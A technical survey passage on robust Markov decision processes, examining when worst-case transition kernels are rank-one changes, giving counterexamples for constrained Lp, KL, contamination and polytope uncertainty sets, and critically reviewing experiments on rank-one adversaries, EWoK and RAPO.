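A faster algorithm might update the policy and the adversary together instead of finding a new worst kernel at every step, but Kumar and colleagues leave this to future work. One obstacle is that the rank-one family isn't convex. The average of two rank-one changes with different radii and directions usually has rank two, so an adversary that improves by mixing kernels soon leaves the family. If it adjusts b and k directly, it stays in the family but may get stuck at a local optimum. This risk comes from the denominator of the return formula and grows with the radius and the horizon. When both are small, the loss is close to γ⟨d,b⟩⟨k,v⟩, and choosing b and k separately is nearly optimal.

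## Counterexamples: uncertainty sets in which a rank-one adversary is too weak

The proof for separate budgets works because the permitted changes have the same shape in every row and differ only in size. The shape doesn't have to be a norm ball. Suppose the permitted changes to row (s,a) are β(s,a) times the members of a closed, bounded convex set C, whose members all sum to zero. The adversary picks the member of C that most reduces the expected next-state value under the robust value v_U, and uses it in every row, scaled by β(s,a). This partly answers a question that Kumar and colleagues left open in 2023 about which convex sets have the rank-one property.

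Several widely used uncertainty sets do not have the same shape in every row of the transition matrix. Even Lp balls do not once probabilities have to be non-negative, because this requirement removes a different part of the ball in each row.

### Zeros in the nominal kernel

Zeros in the nominal kernel, which make part of every Lp ball invalid, can be very common. In a gridworld with 100 squares, where the agent either moves to a neighbouring square or stays in place, at least 95 of the 100 entries in every row are zero. If there are 100 states, a row estimated from 50 observed transitions also has at least 50 zeros.

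Kernels without zeros allow only small radii. The smallest of 100 probabilities can't exceed 0.01, and an L1 adversary may take everything from that state. The L1 ball is therefore valid only if the adversary can move at most 0.01 of the probability in a row. Under a shared L1 budget, 0.01 is the limit for the whole table. The limit per row rises to about 0.05 for p = 2 and 0.5 for p = ∞, because under these norms taking a little from many states uses less of the budget than taking the same total from one.

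The rank-one result can still hold when the ball contains matrices with negative entries. With separate budgets, if P̂ − bkᵀ has no negative entries, it attains the penalty formula's lower bound and is therefore a worst-case kernel. For p = 1, it is enough that every row the adversary changes gives the best state a nominal probability of at least β/2. A gridworld does not meet this condition because only a few squares lead to the best one.

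### A system with two leaks

A three-state system shows how much damage we can miss by considering only valid rank-one changes. The reward is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3. From state 1 or 2, the system stays where it is with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to state 3. From state 3, it stays with probability 0.9 and moves to state 1 or 2 with probability 0.05 each. It starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The nominal return is 8.09.

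The adversary may move up to 0.1 of probability in each of rows 1 and 2 (an L1 radius of 0.2 per row) and may not change row 3. Without a rank restriction, it raises both leaks from 0.05 to 0.15, and the return falls to 5.85.

| Row | Nominal | Amount subtracted | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0, 0.05 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.85, 0, 0.15 |
| 2 | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0.85, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

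The two subtracted rows are not multiples of each other, so this change has rank two.

A rank-one change subtracts b₁k from row 1 and b₂k from row 2. The probabilities of moving from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 1 are both zero, so neither b₁k₂ nor b₂k₁ can be positive. If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, then neither k₁ nor k₂ is positive, and because the entries of k sum to zero, k₃ can't be negative. Neither leak grows, so the change can't hurt the policy. If b₁ and b₂ are both negative, reversing the signs of b and k gives the same case.

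If b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs, widening one leak narrows the other. The adversary can then also steer the system from the state with the smaller leak to the one with the larger. But for every unit of leakage that the adversary closes in one row, this steering adds at most 0.38 units in the other. The best valid rank-one change therefore alters only one row, and it lowers the return to 7.05, doing only 46 per cent of the possible damage.

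The gap widens with more states. If ten good states replace the two, each with its own leak, and state 3 returns to each of them with probability 0.01, the unrestricted adversary still lowers the return to 5.85. A valid rank-one change can still widen only one leak, so the restricted adversary lowers the return only to 7.89, which is 9 per cent of the possible damage.

### L1 balls with valid probabilities

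Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, describe how the worst row changes as an L1 budget grows, with probabilities kept non-negative. At each point the adversary moves probability from one state, the donor, to another, the receiver. Under an ordinary L1 norm, the receiver is always the state with the lowest value. The donor is the state with the highest value until its probability runs out, then the state with the next highest value.

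In their example, four next states have values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table's last column gives the expected value under the penalty formula, which does not account for validity.

| L1 radius | Worst valid row | Expected next value | Penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.8 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

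The formula is exact until the first donor has no probability left. After that, it keeps subtracting value for moving probability that the donor no longer has, and it eventually gives an expected value below the value of the worst state.

The radius at which the adversary exhausts a state's probability depends on the row's nominal probabilities. Suppose a second row is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). With a radius of 1.0, the adversary takes the full 0.5 from the best state in this row, whereas in the first row it takes 0.2 from the best state and 0.3 from the next. The two changes point in different directions, although the rows share the same norm, radius and values.

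Under a weighted L1 norm, where changes to some states use more of the budget, the state that receives probability can also change as the radius grows. Ho and colleagues give an example with values 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, weights 1, 1, 2 and 2, and a nominal row of (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The adversary first moves 0.2 from the first state to the second, because moving it to the fourth, which has a lower value, would use more of the budget. Once the first state is empty, the adversary moves the same 0.2 on to the fourth. The net shift is from the first state to the second at a radius of 0.4, and from the first to the fourth at a radius of 0.6. Two rows with identical nominal probabilities can therefore need different directions only because their radii differ.

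Asadi and colleagues restrict their Lp sets to valid distributions over next states that are already possible. Their algorithms for L1 and L∞ budgets return valid worst-case kernels, but these generally differ from P̂ by a matrix of rank greater than one.

### Kullback–Leibler balls

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a row P from its nominal version P̂ is Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P̂(s′)). It is infinite if P gives positive probability to a transition that has zero probability under P̂, so a KL ball never adds new transitions. This suits gridworlds well. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* uses the Cliff Walking task as an illustration. In this task, the agent sometimes slips to an adjacent square. A slip beside the cliff ends in a fall, while a slip further away only delays the agent. The harmful changes therefore move probability to different squares in different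 rows.

The same paper derives the worst kernel for separate KL budgets:

P(s′|s,a) = P̂(s′|s,a) · exp((ω(s,a) − v_U(s′)) / τ(s,a)).

The threshold ω(s,a) separates the next states that gain probability from those that lose it. Lower values of the temperature τ(s,a) give larger changes. Both numbers follow from requiring the worst row to sum to one and use its whole budget. The threshold always lies between the expected next values under the worst row and the nominal row.

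In an Lp ball without the validity constraint, the next states are compared with the same centre w in every row, whereas in a KL ball each row has its own threshold. For example, the next states could have values 9, 5, 4 and 2, and two rows could both have a temperature of 10, which corresponds to KL radii of about 0.031 and 0.018.

| Nominal row | Threshold | New row | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
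| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.24, 0.15 | 0.110, −0.025, −0.039, −0.046 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.06, 0.18, 0.29, 0.47 | 0.041, 0.024, 0.009, −0.074 |

The state with value 5 is below the first threshold and above the second, so it gains probability in one row and loses it in the other.

A smaller radius doesn't restore the common direction. For a very small radius, the change to a row is nearly proportional to P̂(s′|s,a) times the difference between v_U(s′) and the row's expected next value. The direction depends on the nominal row, so it usually differs between two different rows.

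The system with two leaks is also a counterexample for KL balls. A KL radius of 0.07 in rows 1 and 2 is just enough to raise each leak from 0.05 to 0.15. The unrestricted adversary raises both, for a return of 5.85. A rank-one adversary that changes row 1 needs k₂ = 0, because the zero in that row's second entry must stay zero. Changing row 2 as well requires k₁ = 0, which makes k₃ zero too, so neither row changes. The rank-one adversary can therefore change only one of the two rows, and the return is again 7.05. It is weaker than the unrestricted adversary at every radius, however small.

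Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that inverting the matrix I − γP̂^πA, where A is diagonal, might handle KL sets. But multiplying the kernel on the right by a diagonal matrix rescales each next state's probability by the same factor in every row. The factors in the KL formula usually vary between rows, so a single diagonal matrix is not enough. Even when they don't vary, the change from P̂ generally has high rank, so the Sherman–Morrison formula no longer gives the inverse.

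### Contamination sets

In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − r, and with probability r the adversary chooses it:

P = (1 − r)P̂ + rQ, for any transition kernel Q.

Every such P is valid. The adversary does best to send the system to the worst state, w, from every state, so each row of Q puts probability 1 on w. The resulting kernel differs from P̂ by r(Q − P̂), which usually has high rank. However, it differs from (1 − r)P̂ by only rQ, which has rank one because all rows of Q are the same, so the inversion formula applies once the analyst replaces P̂ with (1 − r)P̂. The common-shape condition also explains this result, since the set of permitted values for each row has the same shape, shifted by the corresponding row of (1 − r)P̂.

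The calculation turns out to be simple. Shrinking the kernel by 1 − r has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − r). Let v′ and J′ be the nominal values and return with the lower discount factor. The Bellman equation under the worst kernel is

u = R^π + γ(1 − r)P̂^πu + γr u(w)**1**.

The last term adds the same amount to every state, so u equals v′ plus a constant. Solving for that constant gives

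J_U = J′ + γr v′(w)/(1 − γ).

Since u and v′ differ by a constant, they have the same worst state. One can find w by evaluating the policy once with the lower discount factor, without solving a robust problem.

Suppose r = 0.1 in every row of the system with two leaks. The lower discount factor is 0.81, which gives values of 4.58 for states 1 and 2 and 1.37 for state 3. The robust return is 4.58 + 0.9 × 1.37, or 5.81. Evaluating the policy directly under the worst kernel gives the same return, although that kernel differs from P̂ by a matrix of rank two.

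Contamination sets are easy to compute with, but they can be unrealistic when a zero transition probability means that a move is physically impossible. In a gridworld, for example, the adversary can make the agent jump to the worst square from any other square.

### Rows with sets of their own

Different rows can also have different directions when every nominal probability is positive and every permitted kernel is valid. Mixed norms can cause this, and so can sets built from knowledge about the system. Suppose a robot can be in one of three positions along a track. In one state, the engineers are unsure how often it stops in the first position instead of the second. In another, they are unsure how often it stops in the second instead of the third. The permitted changes are then multiples of (1, −1, 0) in one row and of (0, 1, −1) in the other.

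Each row's set is then a line segment, the simplest kind of polytope. If the second position is better than the third but worse than the first, the worst kernel moves the first row towards the second position and the second row towards the third. No rank-one change can do both, however short the segments are. A rank-one change can also fall short for general polytopes, because the worst kernel puts each row at a corner of its set, and the changes that move the rows there need not be multiples of a single vector. With S states, the worst change can have any rank up to S − 1.

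### Low-rank kernels and low-rank changes

Factor models impose low rank on the kernel itself. In the model of Goyal and Grand-Clément, each row is a mixture of m distributions over next states,

P(·|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a)wᵢ,

with known weights uᵢ(s,a) and uncertain factors wᵢ. The kernel then has rank at most m.

The factored form alone guarantees nothing, because any uncertainty set fits it if each state-action pair has its own factor. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore assume that the adversary chooses each factor from a separate set. An optimal robust policy can then be computed efficiently, even though the rows of the kernel are coupled, and it can be deterministic. They obtain the factors from an estimated kernel by nonnegative matrix factorisation. In two examples, their policies did better than policies built for a separate budget for each state, under the nominal kernel and in the worst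 case.

A kernel of low rank does not have to be close to the nominal kernel in rank, or the other way round. If every state leads back to itself, P̂ is the identity matrix and has rank S, and a rank-one change leaves a rank of at least S − 1. The two ideas do meet in one case. Suppose that each factor wᵢ ranges over an Lp ball of radius βᵢ, with the same norm for all factors and no trouble with validity. Every factor then faces the same v_U, so the adversary moves them all in the same direction k. Each row changes by the weighted sum of these moves, which gives

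P = P̂ − bkᵀ, with b(s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a)βᵢ.

The worst kernel is again a rank-one change, although the uncertainty set is neither a set with separate row budgets nor a shared ball.

The known weights may be uncertain too. In *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2024) let the adversary change both φ and μ in a kernel whose entries are inner products ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩ of vectors with m components. The resulting change can have rank up to 2m. Changing φ and μ separately can also produce rows that no longer sum to one. Hu and colleagues observe that preventing this takes on the order of SA extra constraints and makes the adversary's problem highly non-convex. They instead perturb two vectors of length m at each time step: the policy's average feature vector and the vector that produces the Q-values. This smaller problem reduces to a semidefinite program,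 a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

### Two errors in opposite directions

If an analyst uses rank-one changes outside the sets that the theorems cover, the calculated robust return can be too low or too high. It is too low if the analyst ignores validity, because the adversary then has too many kernels to choose from. Searching only the valid rank-one changes leaves out kernels that the adversary should have, so the calculated return is too high.

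The system with two leaks shows both, if state 2 pays slightly less than state 1.

| Reward in state 2 | Nominal return | Ignoring validity | Worst valid kernel | Worst valid rank-one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.09 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 7.05 |
| 0.8 | 7.28 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 6.18 |

When states 1 and 2 both have reward 1, ignoring validity gives the correct return, but from an invalid kernel. For instance, k = (¼, ¼, −½) changes row 1 to (0.90, −0.05, 0.15). The negative entry does not affect the return because states 1 and 2 have the same value, so taking 0.05 from each lowers the return as much as taking 0.1 from one. When state 2 has reward 0.8, the adversary does more damage by taking probability from state 1 in both rows. Row 2 puts no probability on state 1, so the formula overstates the damage.

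If the penalty formula gives a return of 4.90, no valid kernel in the set can push the policy's return below that, but the formula is too cautious. A decision-maker who relies on it would reject this policy in favour of one with a guaranteed return of 5.0, although the rejected policy's true worst-case return is 5.26.

A decision-maker who wrongly believed that the first policy in the table would always return at least 7.05 might choose it over one with a true worst case of 6.5, and could end up with 5.85. An attack found by searching shows that the return can fall at least as low as it does under that attack, but it can't show that a policy is safe.

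Together, the two calculations bracket the true robust return. If they nearly agree, the analyst doesn't need to find the worst valid kernel. They have to remain separate because a heuristic that ignores validity and also fails to find the worst change may give an answer that is too high or too low. The clipping method for shared L2 budgets can make both errors.

### Covering other sets with Lp balls

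In their 2025 paper, Kumar and colleagues propose approximating any uncertainty set with a finite union of Lp balls, since their result extends to such unions. The centres of the balls can differ from P̂ in any way. In the system with two leaks, a ball centred near the worst valid kernel would give a return close to 5.85.

The authors concede that the number of balls may become prohibitive, and a volume calculation confirms this. A general kernel with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free parameters. Halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number needed to cover a set of that dimension by about 2¹⁸⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. The shared ball is also a union of infinitely many simpler sets, but a formula handles all of them at once, and an arbitrary set has no such formula.

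Fixed zeros cause a further problem, because balls that cover a set with fixed zeros must extend beyond the valid kernels. The balls still give a safe bound, which becomes less pessimistic as they shrink. If the analyst trims the invalid kernels from each ball, the rows lose their common direction and the rank-one formula no longer applies to any of the balls. The proposal is more promising when the uncertainty consists of a few separate possibilities, such as five candidate simulators with small errors around each.

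Where the worst change has a known, low rank, it is more direct to allow that rank. Write a change of rank m as P = P̂ − BKᵀ, where B and K each have m columns and B holds the policy's average radii. The Woodbury identity, which extends the Sherman–Morrison formula to such changes, gives

J(P̂ − BKᵀ) = J − γdᵀB [I + γKᵀ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹B]⁻¹ Kᵀv.

The only new matrix to invert is m × m. For the system with two leaks, m = 2 and the formula gives the full loss of 2.24. With ten good states the adversary needs rank ten, and in a large gridworld the required rank may be close to the number of squares.

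## Numerical experiments and what they test

Experiments on rank-one adversaries have mostly measured how long it takes to find a worst kernel. Kumar and colleagues timed gradient updates for separate budgets in 2023 and compared search methods for a shared budget in 2025, but trained no policies in either study. Researchers in two other studies did train policies against a worst kernel, but they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets, in which the worst kernel usually isn't a rank-one change.

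### The time for one gradient update

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues generated kernels and rewards at random, set γ to 0.9, and timed a single robust gradient update. Their baseline computed the robust value with SciPy's linear programming solver, which works for L1 budgets because finding the worst row is then a linear program. The table gives running times as multiples of the time for a non-robust update.

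| States | Actions | Rank-one, budget per pair | Linear programs, budget per pair | Rank-one, budget per state | Linear programs, budget per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 326 | 1.4 | 77 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.4 | 351 | 1.4 | 109 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.4 | 408 | 1.4 | 159 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.5 | 469 | 1.3 | 268 |
| 500 | 50 | 1.3 | 925 | 1.3 | 5,343 |

The rank-one update took 30 to 50 per cent longer than an ordinary one, and the baseline took between 55 and about 4,100 times as long as the rank-one update. Most of the speed-ups are around two orders of magnitude, the figure the authors give in their summary. The two speed-ups for 500 states are the least certain, because the authors ran the baseline only once for each. The other baseline figures average five runs, and the rank-one figures average 100. The appendix also gives the 500-state system 100 actions instead of 50.

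The method is almost as fast for p = 2 and p = ∞. For p = 5 and p = 10, the value spread has no closed formula, so the algorithm has to search for the centre w. An update then took four to five times as long as an ordinary one in the smallest system, but only 1.7 times as long in the largest.

Almost all of the speed-up comes from the penalty formula. Kumar and colleagues note that the baseline spends nearly all its time computing the robust value, and that finding the worst kernel and the gradient afterwards takes negligible time. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which uses the rank-one structure directly, therefore contributes little to the speed-up.

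The measured times also grow much more slowly than the theory predicts. With a budget for each state-action pair, the baseline's cost relative to an ordinary update should grow with S², or 2,500-fold between 10 and 500 states. It grew less than threefold. A likely reason is that every call to the solver has a fixed cost, which dominates when the programs are small. This would also explain why per-state budgets were cheaper for the baseline in small systems, since they need one larger program per state instead of one per pair. (The main text has the comparison the wrong way round, with the cost of per-state budgets growing more slowly. The table and the appendix both show it growing faster.)

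The experiment shows that calling a linear programming solver for every row is needlessly slow. Kumar and colleagues did not time Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's quasi-linear methods for L1 budgets, so it is unclear how much faster the rank-one formula is than a good specialised routine.

The timings also don't show whether robust updates lead to better policies. The transition radius was 0.01/(SA), which is 0.0001 in the smallest system. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary with that radius can lower the return by at most 0.0045, when the maximum return is 10. The experiment also allowed each reward to be wrong by 0.1, and with a budget for every state-action pair, this alone lowers the return by 1.

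### Testing the clipped eigenvectors

For a shared L2 budget, the bisection algorithm has to maximise ‖Ax‖₂ over non-negative vectors x of length one. Kumar and colleagues (2025) use a heuristic for this step that clips the negative entries of eigenvectors, and they first tested it on its own. They filled square matrices with independent standard normal numbers and compared the heuristic with the best of 10,000 random vectors and with a numerical optimiser from SciPy. They ran all the experiments on a laptop.

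| Matrix size | Random search | Clipped eigenvector | Numerical optimiser | Heuristic's time | Optimiser's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 4.46 | 0.0007 s | 0.005 s |
| 100 | 11.95 | 16.44 | 17.19 | 0.001 s | 0.28 s |
| 1,000 | 33.91 | 51.64 | 54.25 | 0.17 s | 314 s |

Across all eight sizes tested, the heuristic came within 7 per cent of the optimiser, far better than its guarantee of 71 per cent. It was also about 1,800 times faster at the largest size.

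The paper describes the optimiser's answers as exact, but a local method can't guarantee this when it maximises a convex function. For large matrices, Chevet's inequality, a standard result on random matrices, provides an independent check. It limits the expected maximum to about √n + √(n/2), which is 54.0 for n = 1,000. The optimiser's 54.25 is therefore about as good as possible for a single random matrix.

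Random search does badly because almost all vectors give nearly the same result. When the entries of A are independent standard normals, a vector chosen independently of A gives a length of about √n, or 31.6 for n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The best of ten thousand attempts reached 33.9.

These matrices have no particular structure, unlike those in the bisection, which contain the values and visit counts of a decision process. A small error in this step can also grow into a larger one in the penalty, so the next experiment, which runs the whole algorithm, is more informative.

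### Four searches for the worst kernel

Kumar and colleagues generated the nominal kernel, rewards and policy at random, with 8 actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform starting distribution. The standard radius was 0.01, and further runs used 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1. Each of four methods had the same computing time to find as large a penalty as possible:

- bisection with the clipped eigenvectors
- SLSQP, a standard local optimiser, which adjusts b and k directly
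- random sampling of b and k
- random sampling of kernels from the whole ball

Bisection found much larger penalties than either form of random sampling. SLSQP did slightly better than bisection on average but sometimes stopped at a poor local optimum, most visibly at a radius of 0.005. In one run, bisection finished in 0.14 seconds while the random search was still improving slowly. The authors call bisection's answer optimal, but they had no independent optimum to compare it with.

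SLSQP's higher average implies that bisection missed some of the damage. Apart from the question of validity, every pair (b, k) that SLSQP finds is a permitted change, so the true penalty is at least the loss from that pair. Clipping can only lower F(λ), which makes the bisection stop too early. An analyst could run both methods and keep the larger penalty, but this would still be only a lower bound on the damage.

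Random sampling should do worse when there are more states. For a small radius, the damage from a change is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that change and the worst one, and in a space with many dimensions, almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The preprint gives the number of states as 128 in the caption to the main convergence plot but as 8 in the text.

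| States | Free parameters in the kernel | Best of a million random kernels, as a share of the worst damage | Random kernels needed to reach half the worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 448 | about 22% | about 10²⁹ |
| 128 | 130,048 | about 1.3% | more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

These figures assume that the sampler is equally likely to pick any direction. They show that beating random sampling means little, since any method that uses the slope of the return would do so easily. Random sampling does much better when it is restricted to rank-one changes. With 128 states, the best of a million random pairs (b, k) should reach roughly 30 per cent of the worst damage, because k has only 127 free parameters and any non-negative b already has roughly the right direction. This gain comes from the theorem, which identifies the changes to sample.

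The comparison with random kernels can't test the theorem. A kernel in the ball that did more damage than every rank-one change would be a counterexample, but random sampling would almost certainly miss it. A gradient search over the whole ball would be a more serious attempt to find one.

Random systems are also unusually easy. Suppose that the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, with the kernel's rows and the policy rescaled to sum to one. With 128 states, every next state is almost equally likely from every current state. Redirecting one step therefore has little effect on later ones, and the feedback that multiplied the loss by six in the two-state system is almost absent. A radius of 0.01 lowers a return of about 5 by only about 0.004. The denominator in the return formula stays within about 1 per cent of 1, so the small-radius estimate γβ‖x‖₂κ₂(v) would give nearly the same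 penalty without any search.

Kumar and colleagues do not mention checking that the sampled kernels were valid. Their theory assumes a radius small enough to rule out negative probabilities, but with 128 states the average probability is 0.0078, and a budget of 0.01 can push many entries below zero. A typical random kernel from the ball would have around 90 negative entries out of 131,072. These entries are so close to zero that they hardly affect the return. Ignoring validity could matter much more in a sparse system, where most transitions are impossible, as the system with two leaks showed.

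The appendix's pseudocode contains another error. It compares F(λ) with the tolerance of 0.001 instead of with λ. Anyone who copied it literally would get the wrong penalty.

### EWoK: training on bad luck

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* introduces EWoK, a method that trains a policy under an estimate of the worst KL kernel. That kernel reweights next states exponentially, and EWoK can imitate the reweighting with a simulator, without access to the transition probabilities.

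1. The policy chooses an action.
2. The simulator draws N possible next states from the nominal kernel.
3. A neural network estimates the value of each one.
4. EWoK picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(−v/τ), where τ is a temperature, and the simulation continues from there.
5. Any ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy and the values from the resulting data.

Suppose the simulator draws four states with values 9, 5, 4 and 2. With a temperature of 5, EWoK picks them with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.41, so the expected next value falls from 5 to 3.91. Lower temperatures make the training harsher. But EWoK can choose only among the states it has drawn, so with N draws it can raise the probability of a rare accident at most N-fold.

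For a fixed policy and exact calculations, repeatedly re-estimating the kernel provably converges to the worst one, with the error in the values shrinking by a factor of γ each time. The practical version uses a single temperature for all states and actions, whereas a KL set with fixed radii needs a different temperature for each pair.

The first test of the method used Cliff Walking, which is small enough to solve exactly. The best nominal policy walks along the cliff edge despite a small chance of slipping, while the best robust policy stays away from the edge. Using only samples from the nominal kernel, EWoK learned a policy close to the robust one.

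The larger tests were Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and three tasks in which a simulated two-legged body stands, walks or runs. EWoK was combined with two standard learning algorithms in Cartpole and two others in the two-legged tasks. Each policy was trained in the nominal environment, and then the noise or the physics was changed, for example the length of the pole, gravity, or the damping in the joints.

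In Cartpole, adding EWoK improved the algorithms' performance when conditions differed from the nominal ones. EWoK also beat domain randomisation, a common method that varies the simulator's parameters during training. This is a strong result because domain randomisation had the advantage of a separate policy for each parameter, trained on different values of that parameter, while EWoK was trained once without those changes. In the walking tasks, EWoK generally beat the ordinary algorithms, but the running policy received less reward under nominal conditions.

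Lower temperatures usually made the walking policies more robust, though according to the paper, too low a temperature makes a policy overcautious. Very small values of N limited the benefit, and larger ones didn't always help.

EWoK needs randomness in the simulator. If the same action from the same state always has the same result, all N draws are identical and there is nothing to choose between. The experiments therefore add noise to the state in Cartpole and to the actions in the walking tasks, where the adversary can only select unfavorable action noise. Longer thighs or stiffer joints can produce movements that no such noise would produce, so the theory doesn't predict that EWoK will help with them, although in the experiments it often did. The method also needs a simulator that can replay a step many times from the same state, which a physical robot can't do.

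A rank-one adversary would be harder to add to such a simulator. EWoK only reweights outcomes the simulator has produced. An L2 adversary, however, moves probability to every state of below-average value, including states the robot could not reach in one step, so the simulator would have to place the robot in those states directly.

### An adversary with several simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) also uses KL sets, but its method, RAPO, collects data under nominal conditions and lowers the value estimates from which the policy learns, instead of steering the simulation. A second neural network predicts how strongly to weight bad outcomes in each state, and a numerical search then adjusts the prediction to fit the KL budget. In the example with four next states, RAPO with a budget of about 0.10 would use 3.91 as the expected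 next value, the same average that EWoK reaches by choosing worse states.

RAPO also draws next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. A second KL budget limits this reweighting. Changing a physical parameter alters many transitions at once, so the collection can represent errors with a common cause.

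Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged body. They scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, with five random seeds per setting. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, while RAPO's fell only modestly. RAPO also did better than domain randomisation (PPO-DR), training against a learned opponent (RARL) and training on the worst simulated outcomes (EPOpt). Removing either the second network or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust, and removing both had the largest effect.

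In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor had to guide a cable-suspended load along a looping path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces and torques.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
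| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were, so RAPO's lead in accuracy may be larger than reported. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did fly only 20 episodes, all without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

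RAPO's results are not directly comparable with EWoK's, because RAPO trains on a range of physical parameters and EWoK on only one setting. RAPO also needs more computation per step than PPO. In both studies, the policies still performed well under the particular changes to the physics that the researchers chose to test. But nobody computed the worst kernel in the KL set for each trained policy, so the policies' robust returns are unknown.

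### The missing comparison

None of these four papers trains a policy against a rank-one adversary and then tests it against the full uncertainty set, in a sparse model or on a physical system. The 2023 and 2025 experiments use random tables, and EWoK and RAPO train in simulation against other adversaries.

Existing methods are enough for a first test. In a gridworld with a separate L1 budget for each state-action pair, researchers could train one policy with the penalty formula and another with Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's method, which keeps every probability valid. They could then compute the exact worst valid kernel for each policy. The difference between the two worst-case returns would be the return lost by using the simpler formula. A third policy, trained against only valid rank-one changes, would show how much protection is lost by limiting the adversary to one pattern of change instead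 of several.
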